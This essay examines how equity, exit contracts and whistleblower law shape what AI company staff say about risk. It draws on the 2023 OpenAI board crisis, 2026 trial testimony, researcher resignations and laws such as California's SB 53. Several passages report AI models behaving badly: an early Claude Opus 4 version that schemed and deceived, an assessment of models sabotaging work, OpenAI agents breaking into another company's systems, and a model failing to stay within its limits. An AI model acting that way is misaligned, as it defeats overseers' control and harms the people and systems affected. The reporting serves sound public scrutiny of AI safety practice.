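OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, unless the directors reversed their decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned within the next two days.

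The staff had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for their equity that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the buyers had not yet paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman, but the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that he would return. OpenAI had been worth about $28 billion in April, so units worth $500,000 then would have sold for about $1.5 million in the tender, ignoring dilution. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and staff had until 5 January 2024 to take part (HRKatha, 2023).

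Anyone who carried out the threat to leave for Microsoft would have lost their unvested units, and the Aestas agreement would have required them to sign a release to keep the rest. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, by Sohail, relays Business Insider interviews in which current and former staff called the threat a bluff. A typical package included $2 million of equity over four years, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate people for what they left behind. Another said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

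These remarks come from a few anonymous people, and there were other good reasons to sign. The directors had not clearly explained why they dismissed Altman, which would worry even an employee with no equity. Some staff were loyal to him, and others told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. More than 500 people had signed by Monday morning, which made it easier to identify those who hadn't, and anyone who refused would be working under Altman if he came back.

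The tender offer seems not to have been the only motive for signing, since all but 23 employees signed. If a tenth of the staff, or 77 people, had joined too recently to sell anything, at least 54 of them must have signed. They may have hoped to sell units later, but they had no sale to lose that winter. The 23 who did not sign are also too few for a useful comparison with those who did.

The journalist Shontell wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had also helped to draft the letter. If she was right, the wording came partly from outside investors whose interest was almost entirely financial.

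Money probably mattered to many of those who signed, as did fear that the company would collapse. The letter is poor evidence of what they thought of Altman. Two of the most senior signatories later testified that they had not trusted him. The letter also contains little about how dangerous they believed AI to be.

### What senior staff disclosed in court

That testimony came in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission to enrich insiders. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, lawyers could ask witnesses under oath what their equity was worth.

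Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, put his stake at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Sam Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He then voted to dismiss Altman, but a few days later he signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he signed it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

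OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, about ten times its value in the tender offer. Sutskever's stake in November 2023 may therefore have been worth roughly $700 million, though OpenAI has since issued new shares and changed its structure. A holding of that size did not stop him from moving against the chief executive. His change of mind is harder to interpret, because saving the company would protect both its mission and his money, and either motive could have led him to sign.

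Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also signed. In recorded testimony, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). According to a news summary, Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, she said he had been untruthful about whether a new model needed review by the company's deployment safety board. She backed his return anyway because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

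If this testimony is accurate, Sutskever and Murati are clear examples of selective disclosure. Outsiders who read the letter in 2023 saw two senior technical leaders supporting Altman but did not learn that both doubted his honesty, including, in Murati's case, about a safety review. The testimony does not establish that equity was the reason. Both said they wanted the company to survive, though people may remember their own part in a crisis more favorably two and a half years later.

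Brockman disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion and said he had invested none of his own money (Newsday, 2026). Musk's lawyer questioned him about a private journal from 2017, where he had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Private notes like these are valuable because the writer was not trying to persuade anyone. Musk's side presented the journal as key evidence that Brockman and Altman cared more about getting rich than about developing AI for the public (Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*).

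Brockman evidently wanted independence from Musk as well as money. While considering whether to accept Musk's terms for control of OpenAI, he wrote in the same notes that doing so would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In the quoted passages he does not discuss how dangerous AI is, so they are evidence of a financial motive but not of biased judgement about risk.

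Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Rosie Campbell, who testified for Musk, had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the company had shifted its focus from research toward products, and she left after learning in late 2024 that her team would be dissolved. OpenAI had already dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit terms by then. Press reports of her testimony do not give the value of her equity. She may have spoken frankly partly because she had left, or she may have resented losing a team she valued.

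OpenAI answered the charge of greed by saying it needed the money. According to The American Bazaar, it played testimony from Murati and Tasha McCauley, a former director, to show that its leaders believed massive outside investment was necessary. Campbell accepted under questioning that commercial products require a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Both sides could be sincere. A leader who gains billions from a for-profit structure may find the arguments for it unusually convincing, just as people in the laboratory did when assigned to one side of a lawsuit.

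Musk and his witnesses had interests too. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, said that OpenAI had departed from customary practice. He assumed facts that the lawyers still hoped to prove, including that Altman released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review.

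None of this testimony led to a finding about motives. The judge had quoted Brockman's notes when sending the case to trial, but had decided only that the claim deserved to be heard. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not need to decide whether money had changed how the company's leaders behaved. The final decision remained with the judge (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026)), and Musk said he planned to appeal.

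### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic after four months. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts that reached more than 100 million people, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)). He also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

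In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests. He left two months before any of his would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but the interview does not include its value.

The size of his Anthropic grant is not public either, but a hypothetical figure helps separate the cost of leaving when he did from the cost of leaving at all. Suppose the grant was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years. By waiting two more months he would have secured $500,000, which is a lot of money to give up for the sake of two months. Collecting the other $3.5 million would have taken another three and a half years, so he would have lost most of it even if he had resigned in November.

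His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right or that his colleagues had been keeping quiet because of their equity. His OpenAI shares may have made the loss easier to afford. He might also have disliked the job, or realized that a warning from someone who had just given up his equity would attract far more attention.

Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so owning OpenAI shares does not explain his criticism well, even if he could gain from Anthropic looking reckless. According to Mint, he also called for more coordination between the companies and suggested that a temporary pause in improving AI models might be necessary. A pause would probably lower the value of his remaining shares.

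Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also described a culture in which "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify going faster. He was therefore making a forecast rather than revealing a hidden test result or a broken rule. People outside the company can make such forecasts too, though his experience of the work gives his more weight.

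None of the reports describes what Coxon had signed. He had no vested Anthropic equity, so a threat to cancel vested equity, like OpenAI's former one, could not have affected him. An employee with the same worries and $10 million of vested shares would have faced a different choice, and we cannot infer from Coxon's resignation how that person would act.

### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

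Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over a contract that gave the US Department of Defense access to Google's AI models. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes trying for several months to prevent the deal from inside the company. He wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to senior policy staff. According to Turner, junior staff reviewed it and the senior staff never got back to him. He learned late one night from a messaging group that Google had signed the contract.

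In his essay, Turner mentions neither his equity nor any contractual ban on criticism. He worked in the San Francisco area, so he may not have signed the clause that Liguori and Kirsch objected to in London. Google's shares are publicly traded, so he could have sold any that had vested. By leaving, he gave up only unvested shares and future pay, though that pay was probably substantial. He has said that researchers who leave one leading AI company usually get a large bonus for joining another, but he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote.

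Like Coxon, Turner could criticise his employer without risking vested equity. He gave outsiders more to check than Coxon, who mostly made predictions, because he named the people he had approached, described what they did and compared it with their earlier pledges. He also kept some things private for reasons unrelated to a company contract. He did not publish the full text of an internal petition, because he had told the roughly 250 signatories that it would stay inside the company, and he withheld the details of a lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Promises between colleagues can limit what the public learns even if every employer drops its non-disparagement clauses.

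Turner's motives were also partly political. His campaign began after US immigration officers killed two people in January 2026, and he first objected to Google selling computing services to the officers' department. A researcher could agree with him about the danger from advanced AI but not about the military, or the reverse. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what happens when staff lose an argument with management than of how equity affects estimates of risk.

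Turner was disappointed that Dean and Hassabis, who had both pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, stayed after Google signed the contract. He has elsewhere listed equity, friendships at work and a self-image tied to the company among the pressures on executives who hope to do good from within. But someone may also stay because they honestly expect to have more influence inside. Turner replied that if their influence could not produce one binding term in this contract, it was unlikely to do so later. Dean did leave Google by August, so outsiders who had treated his staying as proof of a financial motive would have had to revise that view within weeks. No public evidence connects his departure to the contract.

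### Criticism from staff who stayed

People who resign have given up some of their stake, so critics who keep their jobs are a better test of whether equity silences staff. OpenAI had several such critics after it agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems. It announced the deal hours after Anthropic refused the government's terms. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted under his own name that he did not think the deal was worth it. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety there, said publicly that she wanted independent lawyers to analyse the new contract language. She later shared analyses that supported the company and others that criticised it.

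Gold does not say how much equity either of them held. OpenAI's awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee the year before, so both probably had a good deal at stake. By then the company had stopped asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced changes to the contract. McLaughlin said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their mind.

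This is evidence against the claim that equity reliably keeps people quiet, but not against a weaker version of that claim. The deal was already public and unpopular, and a critic who persuaded management to fix it might have protected the company's reputation and share price. Employees could also criticise it without revealing confidential information. An employee who disclosed that a new model had failed a safety test would take a much larger risk. Even in this dispute, one current employee would speak to CNN only anonymously.

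Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's posts about seven weeks before the company filed for its listing. At the time, most staff could not be paid for their RSUs unless the listing went ahead. If the two held RSUs, they were supporting a warning that could have delayed their own payout, although stopping the listing would have taken much more than two posts.

Many more people took a public position in July 2026, when over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement on the speed of AI development. That is too many to be only a few unusually brave people, but it is still a minority. Anthropic and OpenAI together employed nearly 10,000 people in 2026, so even if every signer had worked at these two companies, they would have made up about 11% of the combined staff.

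By contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter of November 2023, when signing was the way to rescue their tender offer. Money may not explain the whole difference, because the two documents had very different aims. Nearly everyone at OpenAI in 2023 wanted the company to survive, while AI researchers sincerely disagree about whether development should slow down. Some of those who did not sign in 2026 may have thought the proposal unwise or never seen it. An industry-wide slowdown might also cost shareholders less than it first appears, because no company would lose ground to its competitors. Researchers would need to compare the holdings of signers and non-signers to learn whether equity affected who signed, and those holdings are private.

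Companies have also acted on unwelcome results from their own staff. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reuters, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI staff ran those tests and reported the results, and others at the company gave up the revenue from a new product. Neither step fits a simple account in which equity makes staff overlook danger.

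However, equity can also explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and a second serious incident could have cost shareholders more than a late release. The Astra case also does not test how staff judge harms that would fall on other people or arrive much later, where bias should be stronger. Selection is another problem, because outsiders hear about a release that a company cancels, but they would not learn that biased testers had approved a dangerous model if it then caused no visible accident.

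### Research that companies held back

A company can also withhold a finding that its researchers want to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company delayed papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that publishing was worthwhile.

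One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. This is roughly what one would expect from managers protecting a share price. The same employee said the company had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. Concern for Google's share price does not easily explain that decision, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor, but a general wish to avoid trouble explains both decisions.

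Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses, and said the new rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved. The unit still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a company could publish 500 harmless papers and block the five that mattered most. Letting an outsider read the rejected papers would settle it.

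OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its research on jobs and the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

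Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work and that OpenAI had widened its scope since hiring a chief economist. Kwon's argument about priorities is reasonable, and researchers who lose such an argument may see that as suppression. But the argument would also suit a company that wanted fewer alarming papers about unemployment. Neither account mentions the equity of the people who decided what to publish.

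Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and advised it on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. One reason he gave was that the limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. Another was that he wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that the public was right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest in them.

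Few insiders have described their own possible bias so directly. Brundage named both daily contact with colleagues and the industry's financial interest as possible sources. This fits the experiment in which advisers on a fixed fee were also biased towards the side they worked for. But he did not measure his bias, and he had other reasons to leave, including wanting to work on different projects.

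Brundage had no visible quarrel with OpenAI. The company said it supported his decision to work on policy outside the industry and offered to help fund his later research. When he left, it dissolved his team, which included Campbell. He now runs a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He can publish what he likes on the subject, except for confidential information from his years at OpenAI, but he no longer sees the company's newest test results.

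### Internal and outside assessments of the same model

If equity biases researchers, staff should judge their own company's model to be safer than outsiders do. AI companies publish risk assessments and sometimes invite outside groups to examine the same models, so the two judgements can be compared. But the comparison is an imperfect test of bias, because the assessments often differ in more than who wrote them.

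Suppose a company's staff put the chance that a model causes a serious accident at 2%, and an outside group puts it at 6%. The staff's equity might explain the gap, but staff may also know about safeguards that the outsiders never saw, or the outsiders may have tested the model with safeguards switched off. People who choose to work for a testing group may also have already been more worried about AI. Matching estimates would be hard to interpret too, because an outside group that depends on the company for access has a reason not to contradict it.

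Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates one of these difficulties. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model and released a later version, which it said behaved much more like its previous models. Apollo's assessment was much more severe than Anthropic's, but they were assessing different versions, so the difference can't be attributed to equity. Apollo would have had to repeat its tests on the final version for a fair comparison.

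A closer match came in October 2025, when Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Its staff concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, whose staff do not hold Anthropic equity, reviewed the assessment and agreed with that overall level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. This is modest evidence against a large bias in that document. But METR was reviewing an argument Anthropic had already written, and people who see someone else's estimate first tend to stay near it. Anthropic also chose which assessment to submit for review.

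In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The testers had a financial reason to be harsh, but Anthropic's researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 was overall at least as well aligned as their own models, meaning that its behaviour was at least as close to what its developers intended. They were more critical of two other OpenAI models, which cooperated too readily with harmful requests. If equity had dominated their judgement, they probably would not have praised a competitor's product. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be generous.

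These few comparisons show no sign of a very large bias, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. They mostly concern how models behave in tests, where results can be counted. No one has published a comparison in which insiders and outsiders saw the same evidence and estimated the chance of a catastrophe several years away, which is a far more ambiguous question.

A fairer test would give the same file of evidence about one model to three groups: current staff with equity, former staff who have sold theirs, and outside experts. Each person would write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. A gap between current and former staff would suggest that equity or loyalty to an employer affects estimates, while a gap between former staff and outside experts would suggest that the kind of people who join AI companies make different estimates. The file would have to include confidential results,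 which companies have rarely shown to people they do not employ. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside them, which could make this test possible.

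## Remedies: whistleblower law, contract changes and pay reform

Of the proposed remedies, whistleblower laws and better contracts address researchers' fear of speaking, while changes to pay and outside evaluators address biased judgement.

The differences between the laws are clear in the case of a researcher who thinks their employer's planned release of a new model is reckless. The release breaks no law, and the researcher wants to say publicly that it should not go ahead.

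### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was written for companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

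Journalists and the public are not on that list, so the researcher in the test case gets no protection. Reporting to the attorney general instead might achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The public might never hear of the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature.

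The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. If a researcher expects criminals to direct a model in a huge cyberattack, that risk would fall outside the definition.

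It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The definition, also on FindLaw, is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This might include only a few members of the safety team, or it could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be such an incident. The institute thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is more critical and reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A court may have to settle the question, so some employees may have to decide whether to report before they know if they are covered.

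All employees, covered or not, can report violations of the law, including SB 53. This may be the more useful protection, because SB 53 bars the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to have tested a model for six weeks but had tested it for only one, an employee could report the false claim without showing that the model might kill anyone.

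The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform their directors every quarter. This addresses one common reason for silence, since at least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had doubted that anyone would act. Employees may use the channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

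If a dispute reaches court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This matters because employers usually give another reason for the punishment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk might not have helped her, because harm to children who use a product would rarely fit the definition of such a risk.

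Under SB 53, the state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower and up to $1 million for other violations. The institute notes that a $10,000 fine will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee might. The protections took effect in January 2026, so it is too early to measure whether they have led to more warnings.

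### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would cover reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of likely deaths.

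The researcher in the test case could therefore report a lawful but reckless release. The bill's protection would extend to reports made to regulators, managers and any member of Congress. The concern could reach the public indirectly if a senator raised it at a public hearing, but the researcher would still have no protection for telling a newspaper. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

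Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about failing to respond appropriately. A company that added two days of testing after a warning could argue that it had responded and that the employee was therefore not protected. This risk is real, but the bill reduces it by requiring only that the employee reasonably believe the company's conduct falls within the definition.

An employee who won a case would get their job back, twice their lost pay, and compensation for other losses. The bill does not mention equity. According to Gitau and colleagues, who write for two organisations that campaign on AI risk and whistleblowing, courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts, and one recently held that stock options are not wages.

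Suppose a company dismisses a researcher who earns $300,000 a year and holds unvested shares worth $6 million, and the case takes two years. Twice the lost salary is $1.2 million. If the researcher does not return to the job and the court leaves out the shares, the award covers 18% of a $6.6 million loss. Compensation for other losses might make up the difference, but a researcher can't count on it when deciding whether to speak. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay.

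The bill would also stop contracts from waiving these rights, including by sending disputes to private arbitration first, as OpenAI's old exit release did. This protects people who know the law, but someone who reads only their contract might still keep quiet. Starr and colleagues found that workers often obey clauses no court would enforce. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose making it unlawful to impose or keep a clause that could reasonably discourage a protected report.

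The bill offers whistleblowers no financial rewards (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Rewards might matter to someone with millions of dollars in shares. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. But such rewards are paid out of penalties, so an employee who raised concerns about a lawful model release would not receive one.

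The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has the bill, to back it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

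The Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for AI safety laws, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a president from the other party. A rival draft from June also includes whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would override state laws on model development for three years. Employees could then depend more on whatever federal protection passed with it.

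### Securities Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

In the US, SEC Rule 21F-17 already forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a clause without showing that it silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 over a confidentiality form used in internal investigations, although it knew of no employee whom the form had kept from reporting. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards.

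Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024, The Washington Post reported that July. They alleged that OpenAI made staff waive their right to whistleblower compensation and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. The 2024 exit release had a term similar to the alleged waiver, under which signers gave up any money an agency might win for them. But the release expressly allowed reports to agencies, so the allegation about consent may concern other documents. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known.

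The rule gives the researcher in the test case almost no protection, because it covers contact with the SEC but not with the public, and a reckless release is not in itself a securities offence. It could help if the company had misled investors about the risk. This protection has become more important at Anthropic now that the public can buy its shares, because the company has to describe its risks to investors accurately.

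### European and British law

The European Union (EU) has extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which the institute thinks could discourage whistleblowers around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

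EU law protects some public statements. A person may go public if they have reported to the authorities and received no proper response, normally within three months. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities would not deal with the report.

The directive covers breaches of EU law, so a researcher who reports a fully lawful release might still not be protected. However, it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher could argue that a reckless release violates that duty. The directive has applied to the AI Act only since August 2026, so there is no useful record of how courts treat this argument.

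UK law fits the test case best. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The disclosure can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety, in the UK or abroad, even if no law has been broken. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

Disclosures to the press must meet more conditions. Ordinarily, the worker must believe the information is substantially true, not act for personal gain, and behave reasonably in the circumstances. They must also meet one of several further conditions, such as having already told the employer. Kirsch formally objected to Google DeepMind's lifetime clause before publishing it, which would help him meet that last condition.

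The act protects information more readily than opinion. "The company cut its safety tests from six weeks to one, and the model then gave instructions for making a nerve agent" contains facts about a danger. "The release is reckless" might not qualify for protection on its own, and a non-disparagement clause could still cover it. So the clause may still prohibit mild, general criticism, while the law overrides it for a detailed and much more damaging disclosure. Workers without a lawyer are unlikely to realize this.

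| Law | Who it covers | Whom they may tell | A public statement that a lawful release is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for critical safety risks; all employees for breaches of law | State and federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, Congress, managers | Not protected, though a member of Congress could repeat the concern |
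| Rule 21F-17 (US) | Anyone | The SEC | Not protected |
| Whistleblower directive and AI Act (EU) | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others | Employer and authorities; the public on conditions | Only if the release arguably breaches the AI Act or defeats its purpose |
| Employment Rights Act (UK) | Workers, including many contractors | Employer and regulators; the public on conditions | Possibly, if the statement contains information about a danger to health or safety |

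No one has studied any of these laws at an AI company. The closest evidence is Sockin and colleagues' study of the US states that narrowed NDAs.

### The four requests of the Right to Warn letter

Companies can allow employees to raise concerns that whistleblower law doesn't protect. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing OpenAI's exit terms, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

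The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
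- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, and should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily.

Companies have moved furthest on the first request: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all changed their bans on criticism. In October 2024 Anthropic also committed in its safety policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

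OpenAI answered the letter's second request by pointing to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. An internal hotline meets only part of that request because it doesn't include an independent organisation. The signatories wanted one because employees may not trust people who report to the chief executive, and regulators may not understand a technical warning.

The third request depends on what counts as a trade secret. A training method plainly does, but a company could claim that a failed safety test does too, since competitors might learn from it. The letter doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes. US law allows people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other breach of law, but this exception doesn't cover warnings about a lawful model release. One answer would be to let the independent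 organisation decide which details a researcher must leave out, so that the researcher could publish the conclusion without revealing the method.

The fourth request was the most demanding, and none of the companies accepted it in 2024. They had a serious reason to refuse, because a researcher who wrongly decides that other processes have failed could publish something that helps attackers. But of the four requests, only this one would have let a former employee publish an alarming test result against the company's wishes.

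### Whistleblowing policies

Employees need to know who will read their report before they raise a concern internally. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that no other leading developer had published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the two organisations behind the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, campaigns for the others to publish theirs.

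The published rules differ in what they cover. OpenAI's policy covers concerns about the company in general and provides an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't help a researcher who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation and lists places to report misconduct. Like most such codes, it was written for the whole workforce and barely covers disagreements over how dangerous a model is.

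A written promise doesn't show that a channel for raising safety concerns works. Companies could publish how many concerns they received each year, how many were anonymous, how long each took to resolve and how often the company changed its plans as a result. A total of zero at a company with thousands of employees would suggest distrust of the channel more than perfect safety. Companies could publish these figures without publishing the concerns themselves.

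### Changing the pay of people who judge risk

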